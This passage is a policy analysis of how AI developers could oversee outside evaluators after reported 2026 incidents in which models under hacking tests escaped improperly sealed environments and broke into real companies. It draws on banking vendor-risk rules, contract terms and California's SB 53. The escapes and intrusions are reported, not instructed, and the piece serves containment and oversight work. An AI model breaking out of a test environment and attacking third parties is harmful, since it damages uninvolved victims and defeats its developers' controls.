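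In a pooled audit, several customers send one team and share the findings. If an inspection takes five days of an evaluator's time and four developers each inspect twice a year, the evaluator spends 40 days a year on inspections, whereas two pooled inspections would take 10. DORA refers to pools of auditors and gives more detail on pooled penetration tests, in which the vendor hires the tester, one financial firm directs the test for the group, and every firm remains fully responsible for the test's impact. However, a pooled team tends to concentrate on what the customers have in common and may never look at an exercise that one developer recently ordered.

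The third method is to read a report that the vendor has already bought. The best known is the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an independent accounting firm examines a vendor's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year, and lists the tests and any failures.

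The vendor describes its own controls and chooses which of its systems the report covers. An evaluator could therefore have an excellent report that covers how it protects its customers' passwords and its staff's laptops but leaves out the networks where models practise hacking. The customer has to check that the report covers the work it is buying. These reports also commonly list controls that the customer has to operate itself, and a customer that reads only the auditor's opinion will miss them.

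| Method | What it could reveal about an evaluator | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Open connections, undocumented changes, staff who do not know how to stop a run | Faults that appear after the inspectors leave |
| Pooled audit | Weaknesses in the systems that all customers share | Settings for one customer's exercise |
| SOC 2 report | Whether routine security controls worked over several months | Anything outside the scope that the evaluator chose |
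| Network test before each round | An open route on the day it matters | Poor management, weak training, flaws nobody knows about |

The check in the last row is the most likely to have caught Irregular's open connections, though it is not strictly an audit. The inspections are better for finding out why a connection was open and whether that is likely to happen again.

American regulators may soon put less weight on visits to vendors. Morrison Foerster explain that, under the replacement guidance proposed in September 2026, a bank could decide that other factors make up for a vendor's refusal to allow visits, and could draw on the work of a consortium, a standards body or outside auditors. The certification body that the FDIC wants to help create would be one such source. *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), a draft term sheet from July, describes it as a voluntary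 public-private partnership. Shared assurance could work well for evaluators, provided that somebody still tests the network before each round.

### Rights that nobody uses

Anthropic already had the transcripts that recorded its models' break-ins, but it overlooked them for months. A right to audit Irregular would have given it access to more records, but it might not have read those either.

A right to inspect may make a vendor slightly more careful, because the vendor can't be sure the customer won't use it. That effect disappears once the vendor learns that the customer never inspects. The customer's executives may still feel safer for having the clause, but it doesn't make anyone outside the company safer. TSB had detailed contracts with Sabis, and regulators still fined TSB for what it had failed to check.

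How often the developer inspects also matters. Suppose an evaluator's network develops a fault at a random point in the year and the developer inspects it once a year. Even if the inspectors never miss anything, the fault will have existed for six months on average when they find it. If each round of tests took two or three days, the evaluator could run dozens of rounds in that time.

A developer can deal with this by making inspection a condition of testing. The contract could require an auditor to inspect each environment before any model with reduced safeguards enters it, with permission lapsing after six months, a major change to the network or any incident. The developer would then have a strong reason to send auditors, because it would get no results without them. The contract should also set deadlines for repairs, since an inspection report does not by itself close a network connection.

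### What is known about evaluators' contracts

The contracts between Irregular and its customers are not public, so outsiders do not know whether Irregular promised to seal its environments, whether Anthropic had a right to inspect them, or how much either company would owe the other.

The illustrative excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 from its agreements with outside evaluators help explain the silence about contract terms. One excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator that signed it could not publish its contract. The evaluator's own work is also confidential, as is anything produced by a model that OpenAI has not yet released. In another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and the evaluator may disclose whatever a law or court order requires.

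Confidentiality of this kind is reasonable for protecting an unreleased product, but it could cause trouble in an emergency. The commands an unreleased model used to break into a company are part of its output, so, read literally, the terms would require an evaluator to get OpenAI's permission before showing them to the victim. The published excerpts contain no exception for warning someone whose systems a model has attacked. OpenAI reported that the third parties affected in Irregular's tests were notified, so confidentiality does not seem to have prevented notice in that case. A one-sentence exception in the contract would make clear that evaluators can share this information with victims without asking permission.

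OpenAI gave more detail in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology. It said that evaluators who test a model independently after its release can publish freely, but that results from before the release are subject to a non-disclosure agreement or need prior approval. OpenAI publishes agreed excerpts in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. It shows evaluators any summary of their work before release but has the final say on what the cards contain. One of the evaluators it named was Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*.

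Two other developers reported very different practices. The Chinese company Zhipu AI reported much looser terms, including a commitment to reproduce an independent report in full, but declined to name its evaluators, so outsiders could not easily confirm this. xAI said it had commissioned no independent tests of dangerous capabilities before release.

The survey also asked whether developers keep records of what evaluators do with their models. OpenAI offered not to store this data, on request and where technically feasible. Zhipu AI said it would ask each evaluator. An evaluator may not want the developer to store transcripts because they reveal its test questions, but if the evaluator doesn't store them either, nobody can search them after an incident.

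All these terms concern secrets and publication. OpenAI's excerpts do not cover isolation, inspection, indemnities or insurance, though its full contracts may. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic promised "more rigorous assurance work with the vendors we rely on", which would presumably need new contract terms.

### A responsibility schedule for one hacking test

Suppose a developer orders a capture-the-flag exercise on a new model. The evaluator will run it 1,000 times over three days in a sealed environment, and the developer will switch off its classifiers. The companies could attach the schedule below to their contract. A real schedule would also name a person for each entry.

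| Duty | Who performs it | Who verifies it | What record proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: list what the model may attack and what is off limits | Evaluator | Developer, by comparing the list with its prompt | A signed list with the final prompt attached |
| Network isolation | Evaluator | Developer, by trying to reach its own server from each machine | Dated results for every machine and route |
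| Target names | Evaluator | Developer, by repeating the search on the day | Search results and domain registrations |
| Credentials: make sure no password or key in the exercise works outside it | Evaluator | Developer, by trying a sample | A full list with test results |
| Monitoring the model's actions | Developer | Evaluator, by inserting a harmless forbidden command in a trial run | The alert and the time it took |
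| Monitoring network traffic | Evaluator | Developer, by attempting an outside connection in a trial run | The alert and the time it took |
| Stopping a run | Developer cuts off the model; evaluator disconnects the machines | Each watches the other's rehearsal | The time each took to stop a trial run |
| Evidence | Developer keeps transcripts; evaluator keeps network logs | Each asks the other to retrieve one old run | The retrieved files and the deletion date |
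| Notice | Whoever finds a problem tells the other; developer contacts the victims | Evaluator, by checking the victims against its logs | A log of calls and messages |
| Remediation | Evaluator repairs the environment; developer corrects its prompt and monitors | An outside tester, before runs resume | A signed retest |

Under the schedule, no party verifies its own work. Anthropic and Irregular were each mistaken about the same network, and a check by the company that had not set it up would have had a good chance of exposing the mistake. An outsider verifies remediation because, after an incident, both companies have a reason to declare the problem solved.

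The evaluator performs more of the duties because it owns the machines, but that doesn't make it the responsible party in the regulators' sense. Under a rule of retained responsibility, the developer would answer for every duty in the table, and it would need the items in the last column to show that it had taken reasonable steps.

The contract needs to require both parties to notify each other of problems. DORA and the American guidance mainly cover vendors telling customers about problems, because the vendor normally finds out first. In July 2026 Anthropic, the customer, found out first and told Irregular three days later. The delay spanned a weekend and may have done no harm, but an evaluator that doesn't know its network is open may go on using it. The contract could require a phone call within four hours of a credible suspicion, with details to follow, even if the law allows longer for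 reporting to the authorities.

The developer should contact the victims because it holds the transcripts, which show what the model took, and probably has more staff. The confidentiality clause should expressly allow the evaluator to contact them if the developer has not done so within a day.

Records must be kept long enough to investigate incidents discovered months later. Anthropic did not find the January break-in until August, so deleting logs after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence. A one-year minimum would be safer. If an evaluator insists that the developer store nothing, the evaluator could keep the transcripts itself and give an outside auditor the right to open them after an alarm.

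A busy team could fill in such a table without doing the work. The records are harder to fake than a signature, because tests produce most of them, but somebody still has to read them. The companies could make the schedule harder to ignore by agreeing that a missing record blocks the run.

### Indemnities, liability caps and insurance

A schedule reduces the chance of an accident, but the companies also need to agree who pays if one happens. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. For example, an evaluator might agree to reimburse the developer for any loss caused by an open network. A liability cap limits how much the evaluator can owe, often to a multiple of its fees, and insurance helps it pay.

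The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies suggest that banks ask whether a cap on the vendor's liability is proportionate to what they could lose. A bank should also check whether an indemnity obliges it to protect the vendor, rather than the other way around. It can ask for proof of insurance and notice of any change in coverage, and in some cases it can ask to be insured under the vendor's policy.

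These promises may be worth little when the evaluator is small. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from a developer, and has $500,000 of its own money and insurance that pays up to $2 million. It leaves a connection open, the model breaks into several companies, and the developer spends $5 million on compensation, lawyers and investigators. The evaluator has promised to reimburse these costs up to the cap.

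| Cap | Evaluator owes | Insurer pays | Evaluator pays itself | Developer's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | $4 million |
| $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | Nothing | $3 million |
| $3 million | $3 million | $2 million | $500,000, and it fails | $2.5 million |
| None | $5 million | $2 million | $500,000, and it fails | $2.5 million |

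Raising the cap from $1 million to $2 million saves the developer $1 million. Removing the cap saves only another $500,000 and puts the evaluator out of business. It also adds little deterrence, because a company with $500,000 cannot lose more than that, whatever liability it accepts. With a small evaluator, the developer probably can't do better than a cap close to the evaluator's insurance cover, and should plan to bear any losses above it.

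With a $2 million cap, the evaluator pays nothing itself, so it has less incentive to be careful. A deductible, the part of each claim that the insured company pays before the insurer contributes, would restore some of that incentive. A $100,000 deductible would hurt this evaluator without putting it out of business.

Insurance may also pay less than we assumed in the table. A policy can exclude some losses, and the companies should find out before a test whether it covers a model's unauthorised attack on a third party. Professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, so an evaluator that let its cover lapse in the spring might have none for a January break-in that came to light in August. The limit often applies to all claims in a year, and another customer's claims may already have used it up.

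An indemnity that depends on fault can be hard to apply. In the Irregular tests, the environment was open and Anthropic's prompt wrongly told the model that it was closed. Each company could argue that the other's mistake caused the damage. A completed schedule would help settle this by showing who had agreed to do what. The prospect of paying can also make people slow to admit mistakes, so the contract should provide that warning the other company promptly does not count as an admission of liability.

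None of this limits what a victim can claim, because a cap binds only the companies that agreed to it.

### Would heavy terms drive out small evaluators?

Insurance, lawyers and audit reports cost roughly the same for large and small evaluators. If they cost $150,000 a year (another invented figure), they would take 15% of the income of an evaluator that earned $1 million and less than 1% for one that earned $20 million. Developers might be left with a few large commercial evaluators, and lose nonprofits and academic groups whose main value is knowledge the others lack.

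The objection is serious, and DORA gives small vendors only limited help. Firms must apply its rules in proportion to the risk, but its specific relief on audit rights is for very small financial firms, which may agree to let an independent third party appointed by the vendor inspect instead. A small vendor that serves a large bank's critical functions must accept the full list.

Irregular, however, is a poor example of a company that such terms would ruin. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery. A company of that size can afford insurance and an annual audit.

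For smaller evaluators, it helps to separate the duties that prevent harm from the terms that decide who pays for it. The terms on who pays can be relaxed with little danger to outsiders. A developer could cover a nonprofit evaluator under its own insurance and waive any claim against it except for deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence. Developers may have to do something like this anyway, because some of OpenAI's assessors decline payment, and a liability cap equal to their fees would be zero.

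The safety duties are harder to relax, because an open network is just as dangerous when a small charity runs it. But many small evaluators don't need most of these duties. SecureBio's virology questions involve no target machines, so a contract for that test could leave out isolation, target names and most of the credentials row. A small group that wants to run hacking exercises could concentrate on designing the tasks and use an environment that the developer or a larger evaluator had already paid an auditor to inspect. It would give up some control over its own test.

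Standard terms would reduce legal bills. DORA asks firms and vendors to consider standard clauses written by public authorities, and developers could agree on a common set for evaluations without waiting for a government to write one. A small evaluator would then read one contract instead of four. Its inspection clause should name an independent auditor, so that evaluators that keep their test questions private, such as Gray Swan, would not have to show them to the companies whose models they test.

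Some evaluators would probably still leave the market for hacking tests. Whether that is a loss depends on why they leave. A developer should help an evaluator that cannot afford a lawyer, because it may still do excellent work, but an evaluator that cannot show its network is closed should not run a model with its safeguards off.

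## What changes when several developers use the same evaluator?

Careful developers look for the evaluator with the best exercises, the best security and the most experience, so competitors may well choose the same company. At least four developers used Irregular. Each may have chosen sensibly, but because they chose the same company, its open network affected all of them.

Financial regulators call this concentration risk, the danger that a fault at one vendor will affect the many firms that depend on it. A bank can do little about it alone. It cannot see its competitors' contracts, so it may not know how many of them use the same vendor. Even if it knew, moving to a less reliable vendor would worsen its own service and barely reduce the danger to everyone else. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) describes a 2021 warning from the Bank of England's Financial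 Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. The committee thought growing reliance on a few cloud companies and similar providers could make the system less stable unless regulators oversaw those providers more directly.

Concentration also weakens customers' bargaining power. The OCC (2025) cited a poll in which American banks and similar institutions rated the effectiveness of their core providers, which run their main systems, at 2.78 out of 5. A vendor rated this low would normally lose business, but PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) explains that small banks have few realistic alternatives and face fees for leaving.

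### Rarer faults that hit everyone

Suppose three developers use separate evaluators, each with a 5% chance per year of a containment fault, such as an open internet connection. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one evaluator has a fault in a given year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%, and the chance that all three do is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If the developers share one such evaluator, both chances are 5%.

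| Developers affected in a year | Three separate evaluators | One shared evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 95% |
| Exactly one | 13.5% | 0% |
| Exactly two | 0.7% | 0% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 5% |
| Average number affected | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With separate evaluators, a fault would affect at least one of the three developers about once every seven years. With a shared evaluator, a fault would occur only once every 20 years, but it would affect all three.

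The average number of developers affected is the same whether or not they share an evaluator, so sharing is worse only if a fault that affects three developers at once does more than three times the harm of a fault that affects one. Faults in banking often follow this pattern, because people can pay from an account elsewhere when one bank's payments stop, but not when every bank's do.

The case is less clear for AI tests. A company that OpenAI's model attacks is no worse off because Google's model attacked a different company the same week. The extra harm from a shared fault comes mostly afterwards, when several developers lose their outside hacking tests at the same time and have to delay new models or release them with less testing.

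Separate evaluators may also be less independent than the calculation assumes, because they probably use some of the same software and work to similar deadlines. If one percentage point of each evaluator's 5% risk came from a flaw in software that all three used, the chance of three simultaneous faults would rise about 80-fold, from 0.0125% to about 1%. That is still well below the 5% chance with a shared evaluator.

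Sharing an evaluator might also change the 5% yearly risk. An evaluator with three customers can spend more on security than one with a single customer. If this reduced the risk to 3%, the average number of developers affected each year would fall from 0.15 to 0.09. However, a busier evaluator may also be more rushed.

### How the warning travelled from Anthropic to other developers

Martin reported that Irregular's spokesperson described the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". This pattern is to be expected when developers share an evaluator. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't belong in the group because OpenAI was running that test itself, although eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) included it.

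Sharing an evaluator probably also concentrated the harm, since models from competing developers may have attacked the same real website. Separate evaluators would almost certainly have given their fictional targets different names.

A large advantage of sharing an evaluator should be that any customer can discover a fault on behalf of all the others. If four customers each had a 10% chance of noticing an open connection in a given month, and they looked independently, the chance that at least one would notice it that month would be 34%. The average wait for a discovery would fall from ten months with one customer to about three with four.

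Irregular's customers did not get this benefit in time. If Anthropic had noticed its April incident within a week and Irregular had told its other customers about it, Google's models in May and Meta's in July might never have reached their victims.

Each developer may have too little reason to check the evaluator's network security. If a thorough network test costs $20,000 and saves each of four developers an expected $15,000, it is worth $60,000 to the group, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $5,000. Each developer may also assume that its competitors have already checked. The developers could solve this by splitting the bill, as banks do in a pooled audit.

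Anthropic found the fault and told Irregular, which told OpenAI two days later and the other affected developers by the end of July. The dates suggest that Anthropic's call prompted the other warnings, though Irregular may also have been making its own enquiries after the Hugging Face disclosure.

Even so, OpenAI found out five days after Anthropic did. Irregular can complete a round of tests in two or three days, so another developer could have completed a full round in an open environment during that time. The repair spread faster than the warning because Irregular controlled the environments. It protected all its customers at once by cutting off internet access for every model it tested.

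### When every developer gets the same wrong score

A shared evaluator can also mislead all its customers about what their models can do. Suppose the target machine in a hacking exercise goes offline in 20% of runs. A model that would succeed half the time against a working target would score only 40%. Developers that add stronger safeguards only to models scoring above 45% would not add them to this one.

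Three developers that bought the same exercise could all make this mistake. Comparing their scores would not expose it, because the fault would lower every score by the same proportion. Irregular's practice of testing an older model alongside the new one would not expose it either, because the new model would still correctly score higher even though both scores were too low.

Nobody outside the test would notice a wrong score, because the report would look like any other, whereas a break-in leaves traces in the victim's systems and the evaluator's network logs. Developers might discover the mistake only after release, when attackers used the model to do something it was supposedly unable to do.

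The most direct check is to have another evaluator build its own exercises and test the same model with them. If the results differ widely, someone can find out why. A second evaluator that licenses its exercises from the first would not provide this check.

### DORA's list of critical providers

The EU and Britain have created special regimes for vendors that too many financial firms depend on. The United States relies on an older power to examine banks' vendors.

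Under DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, decide together which technology vendors are critical. Article 31 gives them four criteria:

- how badly a large failure at the vendor would disrupt financial services, considering how many firms use it and how large they are
- how important those firms are to the financial system
- how far firms rely on the vendor for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors
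- how hard it would be to replace the vendor

According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities started with the registers in which financial firms record their information and communications technology (ICT) contracts. The registers let the authorities see dependence that no single bank could see. A vendor they intend to designate as critical has six weeks to object. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* lists several exemptions, including one for vendors that serve only their own corporate group.

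The first list of critical ICT third-party providers, published on 18 November 2025, had 19 vendors. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) says they included large cloud companies, data centres, network providers and financial technology specialists. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, among others.

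One of the three authorities becomes each vendor's "lead overseer". It can demand documents, investigate, inspect the vendor's premises and recommend changes. If a vendor refuses to cooperate with an inspection or information request, Article 35 allows a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The total penalty is at most about 0.5% of a year's turnover.

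The overseer cannot impose this penalty on a vendor merely for rejecting a recommendation. The vendor has 60 days to accept it or explain its refusal, and the overseer can publicise an inadequate answer. National regulators then tell the affected financial firms about the risk. As a last resort, they can order those firms to suspend or end their use of the service. The pressure on the vendor therefore comes partly through its customers, who remain responsible for their own choice of vendor.

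### Britain's first four designations

In Britain, the Treasury decides which vendors become critical third parties. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains that the test is whether a failure of a vendor's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the country's financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from the regulators. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* puts the whole process at about six months.

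The regime took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury designated no companies for the first 18 months. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the major cloud and AI providers. The Treasury named the first four companies on 10 July, and oversight began three days later. They are the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

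The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee these vendors, but only for the services they provide to UK financial firms. The regulators can set rules for the vendors, give them directions and investigate them. They cannot fine a vendor under the regime, but they can criticise it publicly or restrict its work for financial firms. The vendors must communicate promptly with the firms that rely on them, particularly during a major incident.

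In a letter quoted in HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026), the Treasury wrote that designating a vendor implies no judgement about its quality or security and doesn't reduce banks' own responsibilities. It expects to designate "only a small number" of vendors. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, thinks the government may eventually need to designate specific AI firms, but she was referring to companies whose AI the banks use.

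### America's power to examine a bank's vendors

American regulators don't need a list of designated vendors. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a vendor performs certain services for a bank, regulators can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The OCC reminded vendors of this in 2025, according to Hudson Cook's *OCC Requests Feedback on Community Banks’ Engagement*. Because the power depends on the service, it covers both small and large vendors, and regulators can choose which ones to examine based on risk.

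Several agencies may examine a vendor together, so it does not face a separate inspection from every bank's regulator. *Administrative Guidelines* (2012), from the FFIEC, a council of the American agencies, barred agencies in a joint examination from charging the vendor. DORA, by contrast, makes critical vendors pay for their oversight. Free examinations would matter to a small evaluator.

On 11 September 2026 four agencies issued a joint statement on core providers, which the OCC lists as Bulletin 2026-47. Its title limits it to the risk-based supervision of certain services that these companies provide to community banks, so it is narrower than the European and British regimes. According to Newsroom America, the agencies presented it as a clarification and part of an effort to reduce the burden on small banks. It deals with a problem that AI developers mostly don't have, because a community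 bank is usually much smaller than its core provider, whereas Anthropic and Google are much larger than Irregular.

A vendor's customers benefit from examinations only if they learn the findings. A trade group for community banks has asked for better access to what supervisors know about vendors and for ways to share due diligence, according to Independent Banker's *ICBA shares feedback on core providers with OCC*.

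| | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors covered | 19 on the first list | Four in the first group | Any vendor that performs certain services for a bank |
| Who selects them | The three EU authorities | The Treasury | Regulators choose whom to examine |
| Main powers | Inspections, recommendations, daily penalties for refusing to cooperate | Rules, directions, investigations, limits on services | Examination as if the bank did the work |
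| How customers learn of problems | National regulators warn them about risks the overseer finds | The vendor must communicate during major incidents | Banks want better access to supervisors' findings |

### Would a second evaluator help?

A developer can hire a second evaluator without waiting for a regulator. But if each evaluator has a 5% yearly chance of a containment fault, a developer that runs dangerous tests with both has a 9.75% chance of at least one fault, which nearly doubles its chance of causing a break-in. The benefit is that the developer can probably continue testing with one evaluator if the other has a fault, since the chance that both have one in the same year is only 0.25%.

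Second evaluators are therefore better for checking scores than for preventing break-ins. A developer could limit the added danger by asking the second evaluator to repeat only a few exercises in a sealed environment, and by using written questions where those would resolve the same doubt. The developer would not need to duplicate its riskiest tests.

The second evaluator also needs spare capacity when the first one fails. Suppose four developers share a backup that can handle one extra round of tests a week. If they all leave their usual evaluator on the same day, the last will wait three weeks for its round to start, even though each developer's exit plan might have looked adequate on its own.

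In one respect, leaving an evaluator is easier than leaving a core provider, because the developer has no customer accounts to move. But the new evaluator will need time to set up secure access, and it will use different exercises, so its scores may not be comparable with those of earlier models. The developer should ask the new evaluator to test an older model while the usual evaluator is still working, so that there is a score to compare with.

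An exit plan should also state what happens if no evaluator is available. The safest option is to delay the release. The developer could instead run the exercises itself while an outside reviewer watches, but the results would be less independent. If the developer hasn't decided in advance, a team near its release date will be tempted to treat the missing test as unnecessary.

### A duty to warn every client

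Sharing an evaluator is much safer if every customer hears about a fault quickly. In the earlier example, the four customers together had a 34% chance each month of noticing an open connection. If the customer that noticed it kept quiet, the other three would be no better off.

Banking has useful precedents. Under a rule that American regulators adopted in 2021, a bank's service provider must notify each affected bank as soon as possible about a computer-security incident that has disrupted its services, or is likely to disrupt them, for four hours or more. The regulators have also promised to tell affected banks within 72 hours if a material breach of their own security exposes confidential supervisory information, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-32* (2026).

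Neither the trigger nor the 72-hour deadline would transfer directly. An open network doesn't disrupt the evaluator's service, and the tests may appear to be running normally, so the trigger should be a credible suspicion that a model could reach outside systems. Seventy-two hours is too long, since Irregular could complete a whole round in that time. An evaluator that hears of a possible fault should suspend every environment that might share it and contact all its clients within about four hours.

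The warning can be short. Clients need to know which exercises might be affected, how a model could get out and when the fault may have begun, so that they can search their transcripts. They don't need to know which developer found the fault, which model was involved or how it scored. Because the market is small, they might still guess the developer, but that seems a small drawback if the warning prevents another break-in.

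False alarms would also be disruptive. If an evaluator with four clients suspended its work for half a day after every odd log entry, the clients would soon press it to ignore such entries. The evaluator could reduce the disruption by keeping environments separate and recording what they have in common. After an unexpected connection in one exercise, it would then stop only the exercises that used the same network settings.

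An evaluator may hesitate to warn its customers about a fault because it could lose them all. The developer that found the fault may not know who the other customers are. The evaluator could give a confidential client list to an outside auditor, who would send the warning if the evaluator did not confirm within four hours that it had done so. Developers could require this in their contracts now.

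Even if a warning were mandatory, each developer would still decide how thoroughly to search its records and when to tell the public. Other clients can protect themselves without a public report, as long as the private warning reaches them all.

### Who could oversee evaluators?

The three financial regimes apply to services for financial firms, so they would not normally cover an AI evaluator. Irregular's failure did not threaten Britain's financial stability, and testing Claude for Anthropic is not a service to a bank. A government that wanted to oversee evaluators directly would need to give someone new powers.

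AISI understands the tests better than most public bodies. But it also runs tests itself, had its own containment failure in July 2026, and needs developers' cooperation to access models. If it supervised commercial evaluators, it would be judging organisations that do similar work. A national cybersecurity agency would be more independent and would know how to inspect a network, though it might need AISI's help to understand how a model could misuse one.

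A certification body would be easier to set up. The FDIC wants to help create one for bank vendors, and it could also show supervisors which providers many banks share and which control problems keep recurring, according to Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* (2026). A similar body for AI could warn developers when it found the same weakness at several evaluators. But unless the law required certification, an evaluator could decline to take part, and developers in a hurry might use it anyway.

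Designating evaluators as critical would be awkward in such a small market. Irregular has at least four large customers, while a cloud company may serve thousands of banks. Irregular would look unimportant if judged by its number of customers, even though those four include several of the companies building the most capable models. A test of an evaluator's importance would have to consider its share of dangerous testing and how quickly another company could replace it.

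DORA's penalties would also be weak against a small company. For an evaluator with $20 million in annual turnover, the maximum penalty would be about $550 a day, or roughly $100,000 over six months. The power to stop developers from using the evaluator would be a far stronger threat. But if only two or three companies can do the work, a regulator might hesitate to suspend one because new models could go untested.

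Designation can also be slow. Britain designated its first four critical third parties five years after the Financial Policy Committee's warning. In that time, evaluators might merge, close or become part of a developer. The first companies designated might also attract more business, because customers could mistake designation for approval even if the government told them it wasn't.

The American approach suits this market better. A regulator responsible for AI developers could have the power to examine any outside test of a model with reduced safeguards as if the developer were running the test on its own premises. The regulator would not have to decide whether an evaluator was important enough to designate, so the power would cover even a new company with one customer. With so few evaluators, a small team could inspect the riskiest environments every year. That team should report any containment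 faults it finds to every client, which would avoid the complaint that community banks make about American examinations.

This would still require a regulator for developers, which most countries lack. A register would be a smaller first step. Each developer would tell a public body which evaluators it uses for dangerous tests and which of those evaluators' environments its models enter, much as European banks record their technology contracts. The body would keep the register confidential and use it to identify environments that several developers share. If the register had existed in July 2026, Anthropic could have reported the open connections to the body on the day it found them, and the body could have called every other developer that used Irregular the same day.

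## Who must be told, and who pays, when a contracted test harms outsiders?

The organisations that Anthropic first reached in July 2026 had not noticed the break-ins, so they could not change their passwords or warn their customers until Anthropic told them. Financial rules set deadlines for reporting failures, and so do new AI laws, though the AI laws mostly cover much rarer events. A victim who wants compensation has to rely on older negligence and computer misuse laws.

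### How news of a failure reaches a bank's regulator

The 2021 American rule that makes vendors warn their bank customers as soon as possible also gives the bank 36 hours to tell its regulator after determining that an incident is serious enough to report. An incident qualifies if it has materially disrupted the bank's operations or is reasonably likely to. The bank doesn't have to know the cause, and it can report by email or phone.

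DORA requires financial firms to report each major incident three times. A firm sends an initial notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It sends an intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notification, and a final report, including the root cause, within a month of the intermediate one. If the incident affects customers' financial interests, the firm must also tell them without undue delay. It may pay a vendor to file the reports, but it remains fully responsible for them.

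Reporting in stages suits AI incidents because the first account is often incomplete. Anthropic reported three incidents in July and added a fourth in September. Under a system like DORA's, it could have sent a short notice on the first day and corrected it later.

The triggers in both rules are less suitable because they cover failures that harm a bank's own services or data. An AI test can harm outsiders, so AI laws need their own trigger.

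### What California counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

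The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The break-ins in Irregular's environments do not clearly fit any of them.

| Kind of incident | What happened in Irregular's tests |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this causes death or injury | Anthropic found that Claude had not tried to copy itself out |
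| Harm results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The known harm was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | The developers' accounts mention no injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | The models misjudged where they were; Anthropic did not report that they had deceived it |

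The second kind is open to argument. The law lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one way a catastrophic risk can arise, so a small break-in might count as an early instance of a much larger danger. But the state has apparently not read the law this way. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face break-in, which was more sophisticated than anything in Irregular's tests, did not meet the reporting threshold.

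Under the statute, a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage matters only through the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk, so a deleted database would not qualify. Some summaries make the law sound broader. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote that companies generally have to report when a loss of control leads to "injuries or damages". An entry in the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) classified the events at Irregular as an incident in which harm had already occurred, but software wrote that entry and it has no legal effect.

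If an incident does qualify, the developer must report it even if a contractor ran the test in its own environment, because the duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". Similarly, a bank is responsible for work it outsources. An evaluator that has not trained a frontier model has no duty to report, although it could use the reporting channel that the state must provide for the public.

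The law's other provisions on outside evaluators mainly require disclosure. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it deploys a model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. Lending a model to an evaluator does not count as deploying it, so a developer can commission a test without publishing this summary first. The law does not require either the developer or the evaluator to check that the test environment is sealed.

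A large developer may still be penalized indirectly, because breaking its own published framework can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promised that every outside test would run in a checked, isolated environment, an open connection could breach the law even though nobody had to report the break-in. However, this gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague.

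In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It has also supported bills that would create a framework for independent safety assessments and set standards for AI auditors (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*). Such standards would help if they covered auditors' own test environments as well as their methods and independence.

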